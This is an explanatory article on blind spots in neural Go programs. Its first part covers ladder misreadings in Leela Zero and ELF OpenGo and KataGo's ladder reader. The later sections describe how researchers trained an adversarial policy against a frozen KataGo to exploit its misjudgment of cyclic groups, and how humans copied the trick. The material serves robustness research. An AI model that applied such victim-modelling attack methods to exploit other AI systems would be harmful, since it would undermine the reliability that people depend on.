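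Silver predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone with more computing power would one day beat AlphaZero 100–0, that a later program would beat that one 100–0, and that this would continue for at least his lifetime. Fridman asked whether correcting old errors opens up new ones. Silver said that it does, but argued that the program still makes progress. He based this on a theoretical result: if a program could store a separate value for every position in a table, repeated self-improvement would lead it to perfect play, so any new errors along the way would be temporary.

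Silver's own condition was that the program must have enough capacity to represent the game, and no real Go program comes close to meeting it. He put the number of possible positions at about 10^170. At roughly 200 positions per game, the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's longer run contained about six billion. The network has to evaluate nearly every other position by its resemblance to those six billion, and a new error in a kind of position that self-play rarely reaches may never be corrected.

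## Why do programs that beat professionals misread ladders?

AlphaGo's delusions came in positions that professionals argued about for days. The open-source programs built on AlphaGo Zero's design also went wrong in ladders, which are among the first tactics beginners learn. A version of Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against leading professionals, yet Tian, Ma and colleagues, who built the program, found in *ELF OpenGo* (2019) that a stronger version never fully mastered ladders.

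### How a ladder works

The diagram shows the lower left of a position from *How LZ reads out ladders*, in which xela tested Leela Zero in March 2020. X is a black stone and O is a white stone. Odd numbers are White's moves and even numbers are Black's.

```
     C D E F G H J K
 8   . . . . . . . .
 7   . . . . 7 . . .
 6   . . . 3 6 8 9 .
 5   X O O 2 4 5 . .
 4   X X O X 1 . . .
 3   . O X O . . . .
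 2   . X X O . . . .
```

White wants to capture the black stone at F4, which has two liberties, G4 and F5. White 1 at G4 puts the stone in atari. Black can save it only by extending to F5, which gives the group two liberties again, at F6 and G5. White then has to give atari from the correct side. If White plays G5, Black extends to F6, gets three liberties and escapes. White 3 at F6 leaves Black only G5, where the group again has just two liberties. White 5 at H5 gives atari again, and the pattern repeats one row up and one column to the right every four moves.

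If nothing is in the way, the ladder ends at the right edge of the board. Black plays T17, which leaves the group with one liberty at T18, and White captures all 27 stones. White 1 is followed by four moves for each of the 13 rows from row 5 to row 17, so the ladder takes 53 moves.

Now suppose a black stone is already at Q16. Black's move 42, at Q15, connects to it and gives the group four liberties, so White can no longer put it in atari. White also has a line of weak stones. For example, a black move at H4 puts both the white stones at G4 and H5 in atari, and White can save only one. Players call the stone at Q16 a ladder breaker. It is 12 rows above G4, and it decides whether White 1 wins 27 stones or ruins White's position.

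People find ladders easy to read because each move leaves the opponent almost no choice, so the reader follows one line instead of a tree. In the forum discussion *Deep learning and ladder blindness* (MKyle, 2018), one contributor pointed out that most players just check a diagonal band six points wide. In row 10 of the ladder above, the band runs from J10 to O10, which covers the four points the ladder occupies and one point on each side. If the band is empty, the ladder works, and a lone black stone in it usually breaks the ladder. Several stones make the answer less clear. Another contributor, a strong amateur, had not heard of the rule and reads his ladders out. Either way, the player applies the same procedure whether the ladder runs ten moves or fifty.

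### How far one pass can reach

A network that gets only the stones as input has to recognise from a single position whether a ladder works. Information moves one point per layer, diagonally as well as along the lines, so it takes 12 layers to get from the stone at Q16 to G4, where White has to decide whether to start the ladder. In the 53-move ladder, it takes 14 layers to get from F4 to the capture at T18. Both distances are well within the reach of AlphaGo Zero's 39 layers.

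The network could check the diagonal band as people do, by passing along the diagonals, one point per layer, whether the nearest stone is black or white. It would then not have to work through the ladder at one move per layer, which would take 53 layers when it has only 39 (the larger version has 79). A contributor to MKyle's discussion described such a rule, but thought it was near the limit of what gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights in small steps, can find, because several layers have to work together on intermediate results.

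The network's design makes ladders harder to learn. A convolution applies the same weights at every point on the board, so a network that learns a corner shape in one place can recognise it elsewhere. But each layer has its own weights. Although "continue along the diagonal" is the same operation at every step of the ladder, about a dozen layers must each learn it separately, and if one doesn't, the network misreads long ladders. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders, meaning that nothing in their structure favours the general rule, and that they memorise particular situations instead.

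### What a ladder costs the search

The search could make up for what the network misses. In principle, it can reach the end of the ladder in 53 of the 1,600 or more simulations it runs for a move, but only if it chooses the ladder move at every step.

If all moves have the same estimated value and the forced move has a prior of 0.9 each time, about 0.4% of simulations, or six out of 1,600, go through all 53 moves. With a prior of 0.8, about one in 137,000 does. In practice the value estimates also guide the search, and they can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed or stop the search before the ladder ends. White's alternatives inside the ladder let Black escape, and a network that evaluates those escapes correctly keeps the search on the ladder. However, a network that misjudges a half-finished ladder can make the search abandon it.

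A half-finished ladder is very hard to evaluate because one side is almost certainly winning, and which side depends on a stone that may be ten points away. If the ladder works, Black, the fleeing player, has added stones to a lost group. If it is broken, White has built a wall full of weak stones. A network that cannot distinguish the two cases gives both about the same value, so it is badly wrong in at least one.

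xela's tests show how these effects combine. They covered seven Leela Zero networks of different ages, with 2,000 simulations for each test. The size of a network is its number of blocks, each made up of two convolutional layers. In one position the ladder at G4 works. In the other, black stones at Q16 and R17 break it, and G4 is a mistake. The table gives the prior of G4 in both positions, and how many simulations the search then spent on G4 in the position with the broken ladder.

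| Network | Blocks | Prior, working ladder | Prior, broken ladder | Visits, broken ladder | Choice, broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

For the first six networks, the prior is almost the same in both positions, so the stones at the other end of the board hardly affected it. Network 173 has about 40 layers, more than three times as many as it needs to cover the distance. It was deep enough to take the breaker into account but had not learned to.

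Networks 57 and 91 avoided the mistake because they read further. In the working ladder, they also followed the chase to the end from Black's side, and network 57 needed only 66 simulations to reject the escape at F5.

Network 116's search abandoned a broken ladder before finding that Black could escape. After White's G4, the network gave Black's escape a prior of 6%, and the search used 34 simulations on it. The search followed the ladder for 21 moves, up to White's stone at M9, where the value network estimated White's chance of winning at 79%. This made the escape look bad, so the search turned to other moves. Black would have connected to Q16 at move 42, which is 21 moves after M9. With at least 21 more simulations down the same line, about 1% of the budget, the search would have reached this refutation.

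More simulations did not always help. Network 45 had trained on about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge strong amateurs, but it often gave atari from the wrong side, so its ladders failed even in positions where a ladder should have worked. When xela ran it for a million simulations on the working ladder, it used 967,909 of them on C3, with an estimated win rate of 37.5%, and 13,831 on the ladder, estimated at 35.4%.

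The value network can misjudge a ladder until the stones are captured. In the working ladder, network 91 gave Black a 69% chance of winning when White could capture the whole black chain of 22 stones on the next move. Once the capturing move was on the board, the estimate jumped to 100% for White.

Only the 40-block network 258 judged both ladders correctly without reading them. Another forum member asked whether it was following the diagonal or had just learned that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black in this kind of ladder. He suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to see where the judgment changed. The thread ends without that test, so the results show only that the network got two positions right.

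A confident policy can also cause errors, as happened with a later Leela Zero network, number 266. In the position where the ladder works, a contributor called ez4u had White play G4 and Black answer at P15, which breaks the ladder from a distance. White should then deal with the threat in the lower left, but Leela Zero preferred a local reply at Q14. In 1.3 million simulations of that reply, the search tried Black's escape at F5 only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated win rate fell within 2,000 simulations. He reported that a much smaller 15-block KataGo network, which has ladder results among its inputs, handled the position in 252 simulations.

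### The inputs that AlphaGo Zero left out

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui did not have to learn to read ladders from scratch. Its networks received each position as 48 grids. Most described each point in terms of the rules, such as the colour of a stone or the number of its liberties, but others held the results of a small ladder search, showing which moves would capture a stone in a ladder and which would let one escape.

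AlphaGo Zero had no ladder inputs because DeepMind wanted to find out whether a program could learn everything beyond the rules by itself. Silver and colleagues report that it learned life and death, capturing races and the endgame, among other things. They found it surprising that it came to understand ladders only "much later in training", although people learn them at the beginning. They don't say when this happened or how reliable its ladder play became. AlphaGo Zero still became stronger than its predecessors, winning 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a sister program that used human games and hand-made features.

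ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero also left out the ladder inputs. According to a contributor to MKyle's discussion, their developers did this partly to confirm that others could reproduce DeepMind's results, and adding the inputs would have made the programs stronger. The developers had far less computing power than DeepMind, so a skill that appears late in training was a bigger problem for them.

### The ELF OpenGo ladder test

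In 2018 a prototype of Facebook's ELF OpenGo played five games against each of four of the world's top 30 players, including Shin Jin-seo and Kim Ji-seok, and won all 20. The professionals had no time limit, while the program used 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations. In some games its value estimate suddenly dropped midgame, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage this way but could not keep it.

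The team then trained a new program from scratch, with a 20-block network and about 20 million self-play games. To test its ladder play, they collected 100 games with ladders that the prototype had played on an online server for Go programs. They took the decisive position from each game and rotated and reflected it to get eight versions. They then measured how often networks from different stages of training made a ladder mistake in these positions, first with 1,600 simulations a move, the same as in training, and again with 6,400.

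The rate of ladder mistakes fluctuated considerably but generally fell over the 1.5 million training steps. The team cut the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, to a tenth of its value after 500,000 steps and again after a million. Mistakes became more frequent after each cut before declining again. Quadrupling the number of simulations to 6,400 generally reduced the mistakes, but even the late networks still made some.

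Tian and colleagues do not explain the setbacks. A network that had learned a general rule for ladders would presumably keep it when the learning rate changes, so the setbacks fit their suspicion that their network memorises situations. Smaller steps let the network fit the most common positions more closely, but it may then fit some rare ones less well. But the program's overall strength also varied a lot from one network to the next, even against weak opponents, so the setbacks may have little to do with ladders.

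All the test positions came from games played by a program known to have trouble with ladders, and the team described the positions as difficult. The mistake rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the program misread ladders in ordinary games. The test does show that the weakness persisted even though the new program ended up about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype that had beaten the professionals.

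### How self-play preserves the mistake

Leela Zero's users have also reported ladder failures in actual games. These reports are anecdotal, and people post the most striking failures, but they agree on the pattern. In *Leela Zero Stuck*, a January 2018 discussion, forum members reported that the program had trouble with ladders against a human opponent online. One had expected the network to learn from self-play that it could not judge ladders and to avoid unclear ones. Another, Bill Spight, suggested that "mutual blindness" prevented this. If neither copy of the program can tell whether a ladder works, they never play it out, and the training games never show the result.

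Two programs can also make opposite mistakes. A contributor to xela's thread recalled that Leela Zero, around network 157, tended to treat ladders as working and went wrong when they didn't, while ELF tended to treat them as failing. xela's table fits this description of Leela Zero. Networks 116, 157 and 173 played the ladder in both positions and got Black's side right only when the ladder worked. If White always starts ladders and Black never runs, self-play results keep confirming that ladders work.

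*Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum discussion from February 2019, gives an example of ELF's opposite habit. A member ran the first public ELF network on one of the games against professionals, and its top choice was to run out of a working ladder, which would only have increased the loss. The second version briefly ranked that move first, but no longer did so after a few thousand simulations. He thought it might still play the move with about 1,600 simulations.

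Leela Zero's training may have encouraged its habit further. The project tested each new network in a match played on volunteers' computers, and stopped the match if one side was clearly ahead in the early results. A contributor to MKyle's discussion argued that this gave short games more weight, since they finish first, and that early ladders often produced quick wins. He also said that Leela Zero's preference for ladders changed back and forth for a time, probably depending on whether the latest training games contained more ladder wins or losses.

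He also gave a reason why assuming that all ladders work is less foolish than it sounds. The policy network only has to suggest moves worth searching. If it suggests every ladder, the search can read the one on the board and reject it if it fails. This works for ladders at or near the current position, where the search has enough simulations to read them. But a ladder that starts ten moves into a variation may get only a few simulations, so its evaluation depends on the network's assumption that ladders work. A program can therefore read the current ladder correctly and still choose a move that relies on a future ladder that fails.

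The errors became less frequent as the networks grew, but they didn't disappear. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a user running Leela Zero on an Android device at ten seconds a move, which is very little computing power, wrote that he had already seen plenty of failed ladders. He wanted it to have built-in ladder logic, as the program AQ seemed to. In the *Leela Zero progress thread*, another user thought the program was mostly superhuman on good hardware, but that ladders sometimes "still ruin the day even for the 40b networks". He suggested teaching it ladders and renaming it Leela One.

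### KataGo's ladder reader

Wu gave KataGo a ladder reader, ordinary code that works out whether repeated atari captures a group. For each position, the network receives the results as four input grids. One marks the stones that a ladder captures, two mark those that it would have captured one and two turns earlier, and the fourth marks the moves that catch an opponent's stones in a ladder. The network then only has to learn what a ladder is worth, and the search doesn't have to play one out to get its result.

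One objection in MKyle's discussion was that a program would have to run such code for every atari in the search, and might lose more from the slower speed than it gained from the knowledge. The ELF project's figures suggest that the slowdown would be small. Its Go engine took about 1.2 microseconds to play a move, so the 53 moves of a long ladder would take about 64 microseconds. The program ran 80,000 simulations in 50 seconds, or about 600 microseconds per simulation. A real ladder reader would take longer because it also has to count liberties and try both sides for the attacker, but most positions contain few ladders and most ladders are short.

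Wu measured the benefit of the ladder inputs only together with other Go-specific additions, such as the liberty counts. Without the ladder inputs or any of these additions, KataGo's rating after two days of training was 1,168 instead of 1,329, and it took about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Simpler help may also be enough, since a few people had success with code that only scans the diagonals for the nearest stones, according to MKyle's discussion.

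The ladder reader checks only whether a ladder works in the current position, not whether it will work a few moves later, when one side may have played a breaker that also threatens something else. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), posted in December 2021, shows a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero in which KataGo, playing Black, relied on a future ladder that did not work. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network still chose the losing move after more than 500,000 simulations. sunshower had found the position about six months earlier and waited to see whether further training would correct the error, but it didn't. A network from before KataGo switched to distributed training had no trouble with the same ladder, so later training may have introduced the mistake.

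A reply in the thread, apparently from Wu, attributed the error to a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker. He called it a misreading rather than a real blind spot, and said he would see whether the position could be a useful training example. This kind of repair requires someone to find the position first, just as building the ladder reader required someone to know that networks have trouble with ladders.

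For other kinds of capture, KataGo's network has to rely much more on what it learned in self-play. Its liberty inputs stop at three, so they do not distinguish a group with four liberties from one with twelve, and no input encodes whether the opponent can capture either group by a method slower than a ladder.

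## How can a large group about to be captured look safe to a value network?

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beats KataGo by capturing a large group that KataGo rates as safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) calls this program the adversary, because they trained it only to beat one fixed opponent, the victim. The adversary plays like a novice. It wins because KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, which are closed loops of stones.

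### How a game unfolds

The diagram shows a simplified example of the position the adversary aims for. X marks KataGo's black stones, and O marks the adversary's white stones.

```
     C D E F G H J K L
14   . O O O O O O O .
13   O X X X X X X X O
12   O X . O O O . X O
11   O X . O . O . X O
10   O X . O O O . X O
 9   O X X X X X X X O
 8   . O O O O O O O .
```

A loop of 20 black stones surrounds eight white stones, and more white stones surround the loop. The eight white stones have an eye at G11. The loop has six liberties, all on the inside, at E10 to E12 and J10 to J12. Black cannot capture the stones inside, because he would have to fill all six of his own liberties first and White would still have the eye. White can fill the six points one at a time and capture all 20 stones with the last move. As long as the outer white stones are safe, the loop is dead whoever moves next.

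In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move against an adversary playing White. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a tactic that recurs throughout its games, which left it with a 2-by-2 block of stones, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let KataGo have the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is then so strong in the centre that it ignores several white moves there.

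From move 74, White used the dead block as the core of a trap. Over more than a hundred moves, White led Black to build a loop around the block, complete except for one stone, and slowly surrounded the loop from outside. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the group with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the group could not escape, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

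Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost and found a loop, or a loop missing one stone, in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, usually with moves that a player might make anyway to finish a won game, so an escape is weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger. On smaller boards, the adversary built loops and won games only at 12 by 12 and above.

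### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary started from random weights and played all its training games against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. It learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. Its network had 6 blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and one pass through it took about a fiftieth of the computation.

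The most important change was in the search. KataGo's search assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way KataGo would. The adversary's search follows the usual formula on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it samples a move from KataGo's policy network. It therefore values a trap by how likely KataGo is to fall into it, even if any decent player would avoid it. This required running KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary never had access to the weights. The method models a victim that plays without search, so its predictions are less accurate when KataGo does search.

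An adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong KataGo network and have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained theirs against an early 6-block KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. The last network in the series was Latest, the strongest with a reliable rating at the time. They then gradually increased Latest's search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

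The team's first adversary used a different attack. It lured KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Those rules do not remove dead stones, so a few adversary stones in KataGo's territory were enough to keep it from counting for KataGo. This attack won 99.9% of games against Latest without search. The team stopped it by prohibiting KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained a new adversary with this restriction in place, and it learned the cyclic attack.

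Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. The researchers estimate that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computation. It played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but those games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much in the later ones.

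The finished adversary, using 600 visits a move, won all 1,048 games against Latest without search, so its true loss rate is very likely below 0.3%. It also won all 1,000 games after the team lifted the restriction on passing, so the attack does not depend on that rule. The team estimates that Latest without search plays at about the level of a weak professional. The adversary also wins most games when KataGo searches enough to be superhuman.

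The adversary beats KataGo, but it loses to players whom KataGo would beat. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 points with White. The team also let the public play it on the KGS Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. In these games its search still predicted the opponent's moves with KataGo's network, but the researchers doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

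### The win-rate estimate before the capture

Wang and colleagues compared the two programs' value networks during the games. KataGo's network typically estimated that KataGo had more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game. This estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the cyclic group. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed much more slowly.

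The researchers measured the error over many games with cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program gave the actual result. The error is 0.01 if the program gave the eventual winner a 99% chance, 0.69 if it gave both sides 50%, and 4.6 if it gave the winner only 1%. In games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits a move, its average error stayed high for most of the game and came close to the level of ordinary self-play only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with KataGo's estimate of its winning chances collapsing just before the capture, if play usually continues for several dozen moves afterwards.

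The collapse can be erratic. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The players were fighting a ko at the time, a position in which each side can recapture a single stone but must play elsewhere first.

The high estimate also helps to explain why KataGo doesn't defend. If a defensive move and a move elsewhere both lead to positions that the network rates above 99%, the search has almost no basis for preferring the defence. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a discussion on a Go server's forum, pointed out that KataGo also takes the expected score into account. This further discourages defending, because a defensive move appears to waste points if the group already seems safe.

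### Counting round a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the network counts the same liberties several times. In the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, he gave a simplified description of the rule the network seems to have learned. The rule starts at any stone in the group and follows the connected stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. This works for an ordinary group, where every branch ends. But in a large loop, the count never reaches an end, so it includes the same liberties and eyes repeatedly.

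A convolutional network could do this kind of counting if each stone passed a running total to its neighbours, with totals moving one board point per layer. Each of the six liberties in the diagram can be credited to one stone of the loop. If the corner stone at D13 were white, the other 19 black stones would still be one dead group with the same six liberties, but they would form a chain with two ends. Once the totals from both directions had reached a stone, they and the stone's own liberties would add up to six, and more layers would not change the sum.

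If the loop is closed again, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals have each gone all the way round after 20 layers and reached six, which makes 12. After 40 layers the sum is 24. The white stones inside have seven liberties, so a black group with 24 would look certain to win the capturing race. A real network is unlikely to count this neatly, but any rule of this type gives a loop too many liberties.

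The eight white stones around G11 also form a loop, but Wu says networks handle small loops like this well. Such shapes surround ordinary eyes and appear in almost every game. Large loops are so rare that, by his estimate, the simple rule works for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the group is often alive anyway. Training therefore puts hardly any pressure on the network to learn a more complicated rule for loops.

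Eyes may lead to the opposite error. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, Wu describes the usual test for a false eye, one that doesn't help a group to live. An eye is normally false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it, because the opponent can then threaten to capture some of the stones around it, and the owner has to fill the eye to save them. In a loop, those stones may also be connected the long way round, in which case the opponent can't capture them separately and the eye is real. Go players call a group that lives with two such eyes a two-headed dragon. A network that relies on the usual test would judge this group to be dead.

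Players in the OGS discussion saw errors in both directions. In some games, KataGo could easily have killed a large circular group of the adversary's but started a complicated ko fight or played elsewhere. One contributor compared this to the opposite mistakes that programs make with ladders.

In the interview, Wu was more cautious about the cause than he had been in the forum, and said that people are "not entirely sure" why neural nets make this mistake. He attributed it partly to the lack of training examples and partly to rules of thumb that fail on loops.

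### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop itself matters by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. They swapped the colours of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one point. This broke the loop but left the groups' liberties, their life-or-death status and the best move the same, and it changed the score by at most a point. Turning D13 white in the diagram is one such change. In two of the pairs, one built by hand and one from a real game, many KataGo networks run without search evaluated the two positions very differently. Differences in liberties or group size cannot explain this, because neither changed by more than one or two.

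They then looked at the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. They counted the input layer as layer 1 and KataGo's 40 blocks as layers 2 to 41. Each layer produces 256 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, called channels. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the position with the loop and the one without it. The researchers found no comparable difference in earlier layers. The same channels stood out less strongly in a third pair, where the cyclic group was alive. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the loop was already broken in both positions.

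The same channels also distinguish Latest from a later network trained partly on cyclic positions. (That training helped, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) shows that newer cyclic attacks beat later KataGo networks too.) On one real game position, the two networks' activations differed little up to layer 11 and much more from about layer 21 onwards. The researchers therefore think the problem may begin before layer 26, and that the channels there are only where it is most visible.

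These channels change over the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, so they are more likely to carry a later conclusion, such as who is winning, than the group's liberty count. One would expect to find that count at the group's stones. Wang and colleagues did not alter the channels to see whether the evaluation changed, or try to read a liberty count from the network. The experiments support the view that loops cause the error, but Wu's explanation of how they cause it remains a hypothesis.

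KataGo also misjudges loops with one stone missing, as in the sample game. A count that passed strictly from stone to stone would stop at the gap. But Black can usually fill the gap whenever he needs to, so the network may have learned to treat the stones on either side as connected, as human players do. The count could then continue round the loop.

The original cyclic attack also worked against a Go program built on a vision transformer, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a summary by the research organisation FAR AI. The program fell just short of superhuman strength. In a vision transformer, every point on the board can draw on information from every other point in a single layer, so information doesn't have to pass from point to point. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a transformer might learn a similar faulty rule.

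The weakness doesn't require self-play either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two 10-block networks on a million games by strong human players on a Go server. One network was purely convolutional, and the other also contained transformer blocks. On 24 games from the cyclic attack, the convolutional network had a mean squared error of 2.58 and the mixed network had 1.07. If the error compares the value estimate with the game's result on a scale from −1 to 1, as is usual, a network that always estimated a 50% chance of winning would have an error of 1. An error of 2.58 is equivalent to giving the eventual loser about an 80% chance every time, so the convolutional network was confidently wrong. The mixed network was much better, but still no more accurate than a constant 50% estimate.

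### The older trouble with very large groups

Go programmers already knew about a related weakness. Wang and colleagues write, in an overview that draws on discussions with Wu, that programs sometimes failed to detect that the opponent could capture a very large group on the next move. The positions were slightly unusual, but an intermediate player would have judged them correctly. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce this problem.

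The adversary exploited a similar weakness before it learned to use loops. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a huge group with few liberties, and surrounding that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often then filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary captured everything. Most of these groups were not loops. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on loops, which also worked against victims that searched.

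This earlier attack worked better against strong networks than against a weak one. As the adversary learned to beat Latest, its win rate against an early 6-block KataGo network fell. When far ahead, that network often captured stones or defended even though other moves were worth more points, and some of these moves happened to save its large group. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who defend too often because they can't tell when it is necessary. The stronger networks had learned to skip unnecessary defensive moves, which is good play as long as they judge the safety of their groups correctly.

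When a cyclic group is down to three liberties, KataGo receives the correct number as an input, yet its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In those games, a wrong liberty count cannot be the whole explanation. The network may also have credited the group with eyes that it didn't have, an error that the rule Wu describes would also produce in a loop. Or it may have learned that large groups with three liberties are usually safe, which is true when they have two eyes or can capture something nearby.

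### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two engines that it had never trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits a move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 simulations. A normal player of the adversary's level would expect to win none of these games. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the opponent's moves with KataGo's network.

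The weakness is probably much more widespread than those rates suggest. Wu says in the *Ars Technica article about go* discussion that he tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and found that both had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups. The new element was a program that steered games into such positions. FAR AI lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable too.

Human players can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. According to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*, he ranks one level below the top amateur rank and described the method as "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He sets up a small group and lures the program into surrounding it. He then surrounds the program's loop of stones and secures the capture before the program reacts. He also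 has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot and the strongest available there at the time. FAR AI's *Human games* notes that he also captured the cyclic group in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

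In the game against KataGo, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had made completing the loop KataGo's best move, so building the loop was not a mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the loop, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

Less experienced players can capture the group and still lose, as one member of the OGS forum did after getting a KataGo bot to give up a large group without a fight. A later post in the same discussion reports a win with this method against a KataGo bot limited to 50 simulations a move.

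Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which were on the board before his first move. A professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had encircled the bot's group by move 141, but the encirclement had many weak points. The bot could easily have made its group live or captured important white stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227 after losing the group.

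## Does deeper search correct a wrong evaluation?

More search makes KataGo harder to beat with the cyclic attack, but the improvement is slow. Wang and colleagues played the final adversary, fixed at 600 visits a move, against the same KataGo network at several visit counts. In the table, "defended" KataGo is the version the team barred from passing too early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate | KataGo's time per move |
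|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | defended | 1,052 | 95.7% | 1.5 seconds |
| 4,096 | undefended | 1,000 | 97.3% | 1.5 seconds |
| 1 million | undefended | 50 | 82% | 6 minutes |
| 10 million | undefended | 50 | 72% | 1 hour |

Ten million visits take more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, and the shorter times assume the same speed. At that rate, a game with 150 KataGo moves would last over six days. ELF OpenGo beat its professional opponents with 80,000 simulations a move, less than a hundredth of that number. Wang and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from games between programs, that this KataGo network is superhuman beyond 128 visits, so it far exceeded the best humans in every row of the table.

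A win rate of 82% over 50 games means 41 wins, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 69% to 91%. For the 36 wins at ten million visits, it runs from about 58% to 84%. Fifty games are too few to tell whether KataGo improved between one million and ten million visits. They are enough to show that it did better than at 4,096 visits and that the adversary still wins more than half the time at ten million. The last row may also understate KataGo's strength at ten million visits, because KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel there, compared with 10 at one million. More threads weaken play at a fixed number of visits, since many simulations start before earlier ones have finished.

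Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) got a similar result against another program. In *Approximate Exploitability*, they used a method much like that of Wang's team to train a program to beat a fixed opponent, a private replica of AlphaZero. Their program won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Nobody outside the company could test the replica against KataGo or human players. Wang and colleagues' indirect estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman, so this is weaker evidence about superhuman play than the KataGo results.

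### Better judgment or a worse attack

The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo judges loops better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer loops for unrelated reasons.

Some of the decline comes from the adversary. An older version won all its games once its search also simulated KataGo's, although the team had enough compute to do this only at small search budgets. In five of the finished adversary's nine losses at one million visits, it trapped a loop but then blundered and let it escape. When Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all of them. If it had won those games, its win rate would have been 92%.

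Kellin Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions with larger budgets. It chose a correct move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. So deeper search improves KataGo's judgment of loops, although the opponent in these games was an older adversary trained only against budgets of up to 256 visits.

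The finished adversary's traps were harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. As before, each position was KataGo's last chance to avoid losing. They gave KataGo a billion visits per position, and it chose a losing move in all five. At the speed assumed in the table, a billion visits take about 100 hours. The positions came from games in which a large search had already failed, so they don't show how often a billion visits would fail in general.

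### Why the error survives the search

If the value network evaluates a doomed loop as safe in the current position, it will usually make the same error several moves later. Adding simulations mostly adds evaluations with that error to the average, until some simulations get close enough to the capture for the estimate to change.

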